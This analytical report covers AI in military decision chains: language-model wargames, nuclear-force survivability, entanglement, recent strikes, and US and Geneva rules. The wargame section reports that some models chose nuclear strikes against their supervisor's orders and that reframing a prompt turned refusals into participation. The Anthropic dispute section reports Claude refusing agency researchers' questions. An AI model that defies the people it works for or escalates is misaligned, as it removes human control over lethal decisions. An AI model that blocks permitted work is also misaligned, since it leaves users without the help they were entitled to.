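Language models let researchers run such games thousands of times. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had them play eight fictional countries over 14 turns. In each game, one model chose the moves for all eight countries, from trade deals to nuclear strikes, and another described the consequences. The five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now long out of date. All five showed early escalation, according to Fujimoto and Benz. Peaceful moves were more common than escalatory ones, but most of the models made violent or nuclear moves on rare occasions.

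In 2025, Xu and colleagues ran 14,400 simulations with 12 newer models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. Some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning did not remove the risk.

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a game in which AI models chose moves on a scale where 450 was the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 was full strategic nuclear war. All the models threatened nuclear action, but they crossed the tactical threshold less often and rarely reached strategic war. None made even a symbolic concession when losing. In two cases, GPT-5.2 chose 950 and 725, but the game randomly escalated both moves to 1,000. Counting those outcomes as the model's own decisions would exaggerate its willingness to start a strategic nuclear war.

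*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests whether the language of the prompt changes a model's decision. Nine models play a country called Alpha in a contest with Beta over an invented resource, choosing a pressure level from 0 to 10, where 10 is a nuclear launch. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and launching them destroys Beta and wins the game. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game.

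### Why a model's moves say little about governments

That difference between refusing and playing along is a strong reason for caution, because a change of wording turned a refusal into a choice even though the imagined decision was the same. The rules are an equally strong reason. In the contest between Alpha and Beta, a launch brings victory and no retaliation, whereas a real government would have to consider its allies, its own population and the dead on the other side.

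When one model plays every country in a game, the countries also vary much less than real governments do. If the model tends to treat silence as a threat, all eight countries will tend to make the same mistake. Losing the game also has no consequences for the model, so its refusal to make concessions may not match how a leader who would have to live with the results of a war would behave.

The model chooses the move in these simulations, whereas in publicly known military uses, language models mostly summarise information or suggest options to people. An adviser that recommends escalation in 10% of cases would have no effect if officials always rejected the advice and a large effect if they usually followed it, and the games don't measure how officials respond. The games could be better evidence about an agent with authority to act, but only if its instructions and rules were similar to those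 in the games.

Software that only gives advice can still be dangerous. James Johnson argues that decision-support software is destabilising when it replaces human critical thinking, empathy and intuition. Testing teams of officials with and without an advising model would show how often each group escalated or asked for more information, and how often the advised teams rejected the advice.

### The argument with the best support

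The advantage of striking a network first is the best supported of the four. India attacked radars before its most successful strikes in 2025, and the United States disrupted Iranian communications and sensors at the start of its 2026 campaign. American and Chinese planners expect early attacks on networks in a war with each other. This is good evidence that governments attack networks early once they have decided to fight, but there is much less evidence that the advantage makes them decide to fight sooner.

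The argument would be weaker if forces of similar strength struck each other's networks early in several conflicts and the victims could still find and hit moving targets. The advantage of striking first would then be too small to matter much. The argument would also be weaker if governments that feared an imminent attack and had a clear chance to disable the enemy's network repeatedly chose to wait. India's restraint on 7 May is partial evidence of this, though India had less reason to strike first if it did not expect an immediate Pakistani attack.

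## Whether nuclear forces become easier to find and strike

Striking first would be most advantageous if one attack could destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. A second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate, removes that advantage. If two rivals both have one, a nuclear attack by either is suicidal, and neither has to rush to use its weapons in a crisis because they would survive an attack. A government that doubts whether its weapons would survive has a reason to use them early.

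Some nuclear missiles sit in concrete silos at known locations, but other nuclear weapons survive mainly by being hard to find. Russia and China carry missiles on large trucks, submarines stay submerged for months, and bombers can scatter to other airfields in a crisis. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research centre, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that an attacker could undermine such a force by finding and destroying the weapons, disabling the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or intercepting the missiles that survive.

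### How far a launcher can drive

Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher leaving its garrison. If the launcher can drive at speed *v* in any direction, then after time *t* it is somewhere inside a circle of area π(*vt*)². The table uses *v* = 50 km/h.

| Time since the last sighting | Greatest distance | Area to search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 8.3 km | 218 km² |
| 30 minutes | 25 km | 1,960 km² |
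| 40 minutes | 33 km | 3,490 km² |
| 1 hour | 50 km | 7,850 km² |
| 1 hour 30 minutes | 75 km | 17,670 km² |

If a kill chain delivers a strike ten minutes after a mobile launcher is sighted, instead of an hour, the area the launcher could have reached is 36 times smaller. This is why faster targeting worries countries that rely on mobile missiles.

Most of that gain disappears if the weapon comes from far away. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) gives a flight time of 20 to 40 minutes for long-range ballistic missiles. With a 30-minute flight, cutting the time before launch from an hour to ten minutes reduces the total from 90 minutes to 40, and the area the target could have reached shrinks only fivefold. Even with instant targeting, that area would be almost 2,000 km².

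An attacker could send the missile new coordinates in flight, but the United States has not built its nuclear missiles to receive them, for fear that an enemy could interfere with the signal or even divert the warhead. It would therefore have to use nuclear explosions to cover the whole area where the launcher might be. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take up to a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen if it can use other roads or leave them. At 36 warheads each, 100 launchers would require 3,600, more than twice the 1,550 deployed strategic warheads that the New START treaty allowed the United States.

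### What the circle leaves out

The attacker has less area to search if the launcher has to stay on roads, because a heavy truck can't cross a lake or a forest. On a single road, the launcher could be anywhere along a 17 km stretch after ten minutes, or a 100 km stretch after an hour. That is much less to search than the full circle around its last known position, but cutting the delay from an hour to ten minutes shrinks the search only sixfold. The attacker can also lose track of the launcher entirely if it passes through a tunnel or under a bridge or netting.

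Cloud and darkness help the defender by limiting satellites with ordinary cameras, which can see land about 30% of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of weather data for four American submarine and bomber bases and found that a satellite camera could have seen all four at once less than 1% of the time.

Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, but watching a whole country takes many of them. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that 21 large ones could image a given area 20% to 40% of the time, and that raising this to 75% would take 88, at about $1 billion for each extra satellite. Companies now build small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million, but each covers about a hundredth of the area that one of the CBO's large satellites would. Matching one large satellite would therefore take about 100 small ones and cost $500 million to $1 billion,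 a smaller saving than the unit price suggests. The 100 small satellites would also pass overhead more often and be harder to destroy.

A research proposal published by the Stanton Foundation argues that pessimists about the survival of mobile missiles have played down the gaps between satellite passes, which last tens of minutes and are long enough for a launcher to move tens of kilometres unseen. Drones and radar aircraft could fill the gaps, but they can't fly over a rival's territory in peacetime, and in a war they would have to get past its air defences.

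Defenders can use decoys to add false targets, or disguise a launcher as something common. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose launcher looked like an ordinary articulated lorry from the outside. If 100 such launchers were mixed with 200,000 real lorries, recognition software that wrongly flagged only 1% of the lorries would produce 2,000 false alarms. Defenders can also try to fool the software. *The emerging AI battlespace* (Jingjie He, 2026) discusses this threat for satellite images.

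Finally, the attacker has to destroy nearly every launcher at about the same time. If each of 100 launchers had a 95% chance of being destroyed, independently of the others, five would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be 0.6%. To have an even chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.3% success rate against each.

### Whether sensors are overtaking concealment

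*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) makes the best-known argument that nuclear arsenals are becoming vulnerable. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons instead of its cities. For most of the nuclear age, countries protected their weapons by hardening and hiding them. The paper argues that accurate weapons have undercut hardening and that a revolution in remote sensing has undercut concealment. Lieber and Press conclude that deterrence is neither automatic nor permanent, and that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal.

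Sensors have improved. In the 1980s and 1990s, two French SPOT satellites could photograph a place once a day at a resolution of about 10 metres. The American company Planet now photographs places six times a day at half a metre, and plans up to 30 pictures a day. But even if those 30 were evenly spaced, a launcher could drive 40 km between pictures.

Lalwani and Winter-Levy accept that AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search. They doubt that it would make a disarming strike possible, because the defender can respond with cheap measures such as netting, decoys and faster driving. They draw partly on Thomas MacDonald's work on countermeasures for mobile launchers. Fetter and Sankaran note that a country may not use all its countermeasures in peacetime exercises, so an attacker's software trained on those exercises could fail in a war.

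Lieber and Press's argument is much stronger for a small nuclear force than for Russia's or China's. With the same 95% success rate against each launcher, an attacker would have a 60% chance of destroying an entire force of ten.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could change even the balance between great powers. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he points out that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, so tracking them on the road matters only once they have gone on alert. An attacker striking by surprise would know where to aim, though warning of the incoming missiles might give some crews time to leave. Such a strike depends on missile defence to stop whatever survives. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, which Pimpale credits with 55%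 accuracy, and he thinks AI could cut costs enough to put about 100,000 more in space. About 2,800 satellites were launched in 2023, and at that rate deploying the interceptors would take about 36 years. Even at ten times the rate, rivals would have more than three years to react.

An attacker needs to be nearly certain of success before it tries to disarm a rival, but a defender has reason to start changing its forces as soon as it doubts they would survive. Lieber and Press could therefore be wrong about how vulnerable large arsenals are and still be right that better sensors will drive competition.

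### Submarines

A submarine travelling at five knots would be within about 270 km² an hour after someone detected it, a far smaller area than the launcher's. Its safety therefore depends almost entirely on staying undetected.

Seawater blocks radar and most other signals, so navies rely mainly on sound to find submarines, and the ocean is noisy. Winter-Levy says nuclear submarines are quiet enough that they have sometimes collided underwater. Some writers hope radar satellites could spot the waves a submarine makes on the surface. A shallow, fast submarine raises the surface by 10 to 20 cm, which a satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a submarine moving at five knots at a depth of 100 metres would leave no detectable waves.

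AI might combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, satellites and underwater drones to find submarines, as fusion software does with targets on land. But the drones have limited endurance, and a navy would need enormous numbers of them. Defenders can also jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Tom Stefanick, whose work Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years.

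The Cold War record is a reason for some caution about whether better tracking would make a disarming strike possible. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, but never good enough for a disarming strike to have worked. By Winter-Levy's count, a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. If all 44 American interceptors engaged different warheads at Pimpale's 55% success rate, they would stop about 24.

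### When one system serves two kinds of war

An attacker can threaten nuclear forces without looking for them if those forces share sensors, communications or bases with conventional forces. This sharing is called entanglement, and it means an attack on one force may look like an attack on the other. The Carnegie Endowment also uses the term for missiles and aircraft that can carry either kind of warhead, and for conventional weapons that threaten nuclear ones.

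Acton (2018) argues in *Escalation Through Entanglement* that conventional weapons can increasingly reach warning and command systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces, including satellites and installations far from the fighting. He describes several ways an attack on these systems could lead to nuclear escalation. One is crisis instability, in which a government fears it may soon be unable to use its nuclear weapons. Another is "misinterpreted warning", in which the victim mistakes a conventional attack for the start of a nuclear one. A third is the "damage-limitation window", in which a government believes it is losing the means to reduce the harm of a later nuclear war, such as missile defence, and escalates while it still has them.

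American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear missiles heading for the United States and conventional missiles fired at targets in Europe. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton suggests that Russia might attack these satellites only to get its conventional missiles past European defences, but that the United States would see the attack as preparation for nuclear war. The victim also can't dismiss such an attack as harmless, because hitting a system shared by nuclear and conventional operations degrades nuclear command even in a conventional war (Acton, 2019, *For Better or for Worse*).

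A cyber operation may be even harder to interpret. Code inside a warning centre might only copy data, but the same access could later be used to blank its screens or delay an order. Officers who find the code during a crisis would have little time to work out its purpose. The intruder can't safely test an attack on the real network, because the test could look like the start of a nuclear strike. Winter-Levy considers cyber operations the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, and the hardest to assess, because governments keep the weaknesses and defences secret.

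### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian long-range bombers on their airfields. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) identifies five targeted bases and reports damaged or destroyed aircraft at four. The munitions meant for the fifth, Ukrainka, exploded on the way.

According to NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, Russian drivers who did not know what they were carrying took the SBU's drones to within 5 to 10 km of the bases. The roofs of the wooden containers then opened by remote control, and 117 FPV drones flew out. An FPV drone has a range of little more than 10 km, and some of the bases were thousands of kilometres from Ukraine. At 100 km/h, the flight from the containers to the bases would take three to six minutes, too little time to get a parked bomber into the air.

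The SBU said the drones had hit 41 aircraft. Its head, Vasyl Malyuk, claimed they had eliminated 34% of Russia's strategic cruise-missile carriers, according to OSW, a Warsaw research centre. That June, American officials told Reuters they estimated that the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten.

OSW says the drones had an AI-based guidance system, and The Soufan Center's *Is Ukraine’s Drone Attack a Turning Point in the War?* (2025) calls them semi-autonomous. RBC-Ukraine reports that Malyuk credited both "remote operations" and artificial intelligence. His wording is consistent with pilots flying the drones remotely while software helped with navigation or the final approach. None of these accounts shows that a drone chose its own target, and the planners did not need one to, because the targets were large aircraft parked in the open.

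Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) presents the operation as a blueprint for future attacks deep inside a country. The blueprint works against weapons whose location the attacker already knows. The Soufan Center says the attack disrupted Russia's nuclear deterrent, but the attack did not hit the submarines, silos and mobile launchers that carry most of Russia's strategic warheads.

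The bombers were also a case of entanglement, since Russia uses them to fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukraine, which gave Ukraine an ordinary military reason to destroy aircraft that also carry nuclear weapons. Under Russia's published nuclear doctrine, an attack on critical military sites that would disrupt a nuclear response is a possible ground for nuclear use. Russia nevertheless responded with conventional weapons, launching a large missile and drone attack on 6 June that its defence ministry called an answer to Ukrainian "terrorist acts". According to the military website page *Ukrainian Operation Spider's Web*, satellite images showed that by 12 June Russia had moved its remaining bombers to more distant bases.

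### The damaged radar in Qatar

On the first day of the 2026 war, Iran hit a large American-made radar in Qatar that warns of ballistic missiles up to 5,000 km away. Satellite images showed damage to at least one of its three faces, according to TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed the radar, according to Army Recognition's *Iran Claims Destruction of AN/FPS-132 Radar in Qatar*. They said they used a missile, but Ynet, an Israeli news site, cites assessments that the weapon was probably a drone.

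Photographs published in April show burnt components and wiring, but not whether the radar can be repaired. According to The Aviationist (2026), the radar technically belongs to Qatar, which bought it from the United States, although it feeds the wider American and allied warning network.

The damage weakened defences in the Gulf more than it weakened warning of a nuclear attack on the United States. American satellites still detect launches, and related radars in the United States, Greenland and Britain watch other approaches. Commentators on the website of TV Centre, a Russian broadcaster, called the loss a "gift" to Russia's strategic missile forces, but this was not a government response. TWZ argued more carefully that having fewer radars leaves fewer ways to check whether a reported missile is a false alarm.

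The United States responded mainly by replacing equipment. It was reportedly rushing a new radar to Jordan, where Iran had apparently destroyed a smaller one. As of April, neither Washington nor Qatar had officially commented on the damage to the large radar. In October, Senator Chris Murphy accused the Pentagon of a "cover-up" after it refused him access to Al Udeid Air Base (Stassis, 2026, *Pentagon barred Qatar base access to hide Iran war damage*). The large radar is north of the base, so a visit might not have shown its condition.

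There is no public evidence that the United States raised its nuclear alert level over the radar, or that Russia did so after Spiderweb or after Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in 2024. This restraint is encouraging but a weak test of Acton's argument, because Ukraine and Iran had no nuclear weapons and so could not have been starting a nuclear strike. The same damage caused by Russia or China would be much easier to misread as the start of one.

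India's 2025 strike near Pakistan's nuclear planners came closer to such a test. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes it as an attack on infrastructure related to nuclear weapons. The strike's location supports the concern, but does not show that India meant to hit nuclear command or that autonomous weapons carried it out.

### How nuclear states may respond

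According to Rodriguez's summary of their November 2025 interview, Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect AI to encourage arms races, riskier postures and dangerously short response times even if deterrence holds. Some of the measures they have in mind already exist, but mostly for older reasons.

| Response | Observed | Predicted or unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Moving and hiding weapons | Russia reportedly moved bombers after Spiderweb | Wider use of decoys and concealment against AI |
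| More warheads | China's arsenal has grown | That better sensors caused the growth |
| Launch on warning | The United States keeps the option; Russia says it relies on it | That faster targeting will make either likelier to use it |
| Delegated authority | British and Soviet arrangements predate current AI | New delegation because of faster targeting |

If an attack destroys a given share of an arsenal, a larger arsenal has more warheads left. Destroying 95% would leave about 18 of 350 warheads, but 75 of 1,500. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, expected China to double its force from about 350 deliverable warheads to 700 within a few years, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. The Pentagon's 2025 report put China's stockpile in the low 600s. Fear of American sensors could explain part of the increase, but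 so could missile defence, conventional weapons or a wish for equal status. A buildup may also lead a rival to add warheads.

Launch on warning means firing missiles after detecting an attack but before it lands. It keeps missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but leaves very little time to decide. The United States requires both satellites and radar to confirm an attack before it launches its land-based missiles on warning, which guards against an error in either kind of sensor. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that in a ballistic missile attack on the American base at Minot, a president would have about 14 minutes to decide after radar confirmation. In an attack with gliding hypersonic weapons, the president would have about two minutes, because they fly lower and stay hidden from the radar for longer.

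The United States could regain those minutes by relying on satellites alone, but the Soviet false alarm of 1983 came from satellites. President Putin said in 2022 that Russia launches when its warning system reports an attack. It is not publicly known whether Russia also waits for radar.

Delegating launch authority helps a country retaliate after losing its leaders or communications. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation if its leadership died. Such arrangements reduce what an enemy gains by attacking command networks, but a submarine commander who has only lost contact must not conclude that the country has been destroyed.

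Governments can also make their forces and networks harder to disable, which gives leaders more time. The United States has begun to build large constellations of small military satellites in low orbit. Fetter and Sankaran expect warning and communications from such constellations to be much harder to destroy than those from the few large satellites that now provide most of these services. The small satellites can also carry sensors that look for a rival's launchers, so the rival may see them as a threat even if their owner built them for protection.

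## National and international rules up to December 2026

The law of armed conflict applies to every attack, whatever equipment the attacker uses, but no single rule covers a kill chain from the first sensor to the strike. Most of the newer rules, and most negotiations about future ones, concern weapons that select their own targets. A drone that attacks a truck may therefore need special approval even if the software that put the truck on a target list does not.

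### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) describes the revision as the first major update. Scharre led the group that drafted the original. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

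That phrase does not require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. According to Lawfare, the 2023 version doesn't ban any type of weapon either, and mainly sets out which ones need extra review.

If an operator picks a truck on a screen and the drone steers itself for the last 500 metres, the directive classes the drone as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. If the operator instead sends the drone to patrol 20 km of road and attack any launcher it recognises, the directive classes it as autonomous. The commander has still exercised judgement about the road, the time and the type of target. That might be an appropriate level of judgement for an empty desert road but not for one that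 runs through a town.

Senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before the armed forces field it. They check, among other things, whether it will work against an enemy who adapts and whether it will stay within the limits its commander sets. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review, and neither do supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other equipment. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons. The deputy defense secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", as Breaking Defense reports.

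In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to go through the senior review. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or the Pentagon had granted waivers. The directive may still have discouraged some proposals. A former official who worked in the office that rewrote it recalls in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon wrongly believed it prohibited autonomous weapons.

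### Whether the directive has changed

*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) reports that a White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. The article appeared on 24 July, so the deadline passed by 22 October. There was no public sign of a new version by early December, and the 2023 text appears to still be in force. A law passed in 2023 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees in Congress, but not the public, about changes to the directive.

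The dispute over its definitions is older than the memorandum. Heather Roff, a researcher quoted by the Future of Life Institute, asked whether "select" means anything more than "detect". If an operator orders a drone to attack the launcher on a certain road, and the drone finds three trucks and picks one, both the operator and the drone could be said to have selected the target. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* adds that many existing weapons, such as a system that defends bases against rockets and mortar shells, fit more than one of the Pentagon's categories, depending on their operating mode.

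How the Pentagon words its definition of autonomous weapons will determine which weapons go to senior officials for review. A broad definition would cover air defence systems that armed forces have used for decades. A narrow one might leave out the Russian drone that hit an apartment building in Zaporizhzhia, because its operators reportedly chose a petrol station and left only the exact target to the software. Tan argues for updating the American definitions without replacing them.

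The Pentagon has sped up approvals for weapons that shoot down drones. Under a memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September, lawyers should review such a weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo does not change the rules on using the weapons.

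Retrained software can make a weapon behave differently without any visible change to it, so it matters who decides which changes are material. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires a new senior review of an approved autonomous weapon if changes to its algorithms, missions or targets make it substantially different. A program that updates its recognition software every month could end up with a weapon very different from the approved version, even if no single update required a new review.

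Congress has mostly asked for information. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers under the directive, which would make it easier to tell whether the Pentagon is exempting weapons from the review. The act also orders the Pentagon to develop a common framework for assessing its AI models. The framework could cover targeting software as well as weapons, but assessing a model does not limit how commanders use it.

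The AI Guardrails Act, which Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March 2026, would restrict the use of autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, and bar the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance or for launching nuclear weapons. There was no public sign by early December that Congress had passed it.

### Anthropic's attempt to set limits by contract

The bill's restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance resemble terms that Anthropic sought from the Pentagon after signing a $200 million contract in July 2025. In negotiations, the company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon insisted on access for all lawful purposes.

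The talks failed, and on 3 March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The designations let the Pentagon keep Anthropic's products out of its own work and its contractors' work. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results, mainly because the laws define the risk differently. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains the difference (FASCSA is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act).

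| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Position in late November | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation in force; request for a rehearing pending |

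The government's main argument concerns reliability. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused requests during an operation. The appeals court found that concern reasonable and held that FASCSA does not require a hostile motive, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

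The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates were enough for the court. The firm adds that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals the court cited.

Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company also says Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. The appeals court agreed that he had not followed the procedure but called the error harmless. The California court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic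 for its public statements, while the appeals court attributed the FASCSA designation to the company's refusal of a contract term.

Commanders need to know whether software will work during an attack. Testing would address that concern more directly than a designation, because a model can refuse a request even when its maker has accepted every contract term. Anthropic's argument about power is also strong. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the ruling could extend the law to American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's plans, which would make it risky for them to insist on limits.

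On 18 November the government asked the full appeals court not to rehear the case, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The rehearing request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, but bases this on only three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive.

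Even if Anthropic had won the terms it wanted, they would have affected only a small part of the chain. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not stop staff from using Claude inside MSS to compare targets that a person then approves. A contract also covers only one supplier's products, so the Pentagon can turn to another company that accepts broader terms.

### The weapons conference in Geneva

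Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. The convention bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, such as those on mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. They adopted the latest protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003.

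A group of government experts had a 2023 mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, according to UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office. Its chair suggested a draft in 2024, according to a UN transcript, and delegations revised it over the following sessions. They agreed on elements before the November conference but left open whether any resulting instrument would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

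On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution asking the convention's parties to begin negotiations. Five voted against and nine abstained (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, ending in a draft protocol.

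| Government or organisation | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Voted against the resolution; prefers voluntary guidelines |
| Russia | Voted against; rejected the word "negotiate" in Geneva |
| Israel | Voted against |
| China | Supported a new protocol or was open to one |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Wanted a binding treaty negotiated within a year |
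| Red Cross (ICRC) | Wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and limits on others |

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. On 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The experts can recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol.

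Anews reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The new mandate goes further than the old one because the experts are now supposed to produce an instrument, not just its elements. But any party can still block the finished text, and the parties have not promised to make it binding.

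The 163 votes for the resolution overstate support for a binding treaty, because the resolution called only for negotiations on "an instrument". Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the campaign's own count of supporters. At least 65 countries that voted yes were not on its list, though some may not belong to the convention. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites a Guardian report that more than 100 states wanted a new law.

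The positions of several large military powers are also less clear than the vote suggests. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's reporting, says that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one, but it lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that opposed a binding law. Those three may be willing to discuss a protocol but prefer a voluntary agreement. The summary also says that diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction, while American delegates looked for a text that everyone could accept.

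China's support for a ban on autonomous weapons may be narrower than it appears. In a 2022 paper, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons as having five features, including that nobody can stop them after launch and that they can evolve by learning. A ban limited to weapons with all five features would cover few, if any, that armed forces want.

Supporters could instead write a treaty outside the convention, as governments did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. They would not need Russia's consent, but Russia, the United States and Israel could stay out. The treaty might still affect those countries if allies refused to host certain weapons or manufacturers refused to supply parts.

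### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers only the last decision in a nuclear kill chain, so it does not limit software that interprets warning data for the president, or conventional and cyber attacks on satellites that serve nuclear forces. A leader with two minutes to decide could act on a machine's mistaken warning and still comply with the statement. It also provides no way to verify compliance.

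After President Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI. If an autonomous American drone struck a Chinese ship by mistake, American officials could use the channel to say quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. This would help only if Chinese officials answered and had some reason to believe them. On the last day of fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025, Indian officials did not at first answer Pakistan.

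The US government said that Trump and Xi again discussed human control of autonomous weapons during the week of the Geneva conference, according to Antena 3. It was still hesitant to accept a binding treaty.

### The parts of the chain that the rules leave out

The table shows the scope of the main rules. The last column covers use in attacks, where the law of armed conflict applies to all the technologies.

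| Part of the chain | Directive 3000.09 | Geneva talks | Law of armed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fusion in a headquarters | Not covered | Not the subject | Duty to verify targets |
| Software that recommends targets to people | Covered only as part of a weapon | Probably outside | Duty to verify targets |
| Drone that follows a target a person chose | Covered, without senior review | Depends on the definition | All rules on attacks |
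| Weapon that selects its own target | Senior review unless exempt or waived | Main subject | All rules on attacks |
| Cyber effect that prepares a strike | Not covered | Not the subject | Rules on attacks if it amounts to one |

A complete ban on autonomous weapons would not have prohibited the strike on the school in Minab, because people approved the target from an outdated record and, on the public evidence, no weapon selected it. The strike may well have violated the existing duty to verify targets, however. Such a ban would also not have prohibited the use of Lavender as the Israeli officers described it, because a person approved each name, however briefly.

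The gap can also make rules easier to avoid. Suppose a treaty banned weapons that select human targets. An army could run its recognition software at a headquarters, have it send each target to an officer, and require one click before the drone attacks. Formally, a person would have selected the target. The click's value as a check would depend on the officer's time and information, which a rule about weapons does not regulate.

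Cyber operations fall outside rules on autonomous weapons because they often damage no object and kill nobody directly, and because the convention in Geneva concerns conventional weapons. If hackers blind a radar for 20 minutes so that piloted bombers can pass, a rule about autonomous weapons covers neither the intrusion nor the bombers, although the law of armed conflict still governs the bombing.

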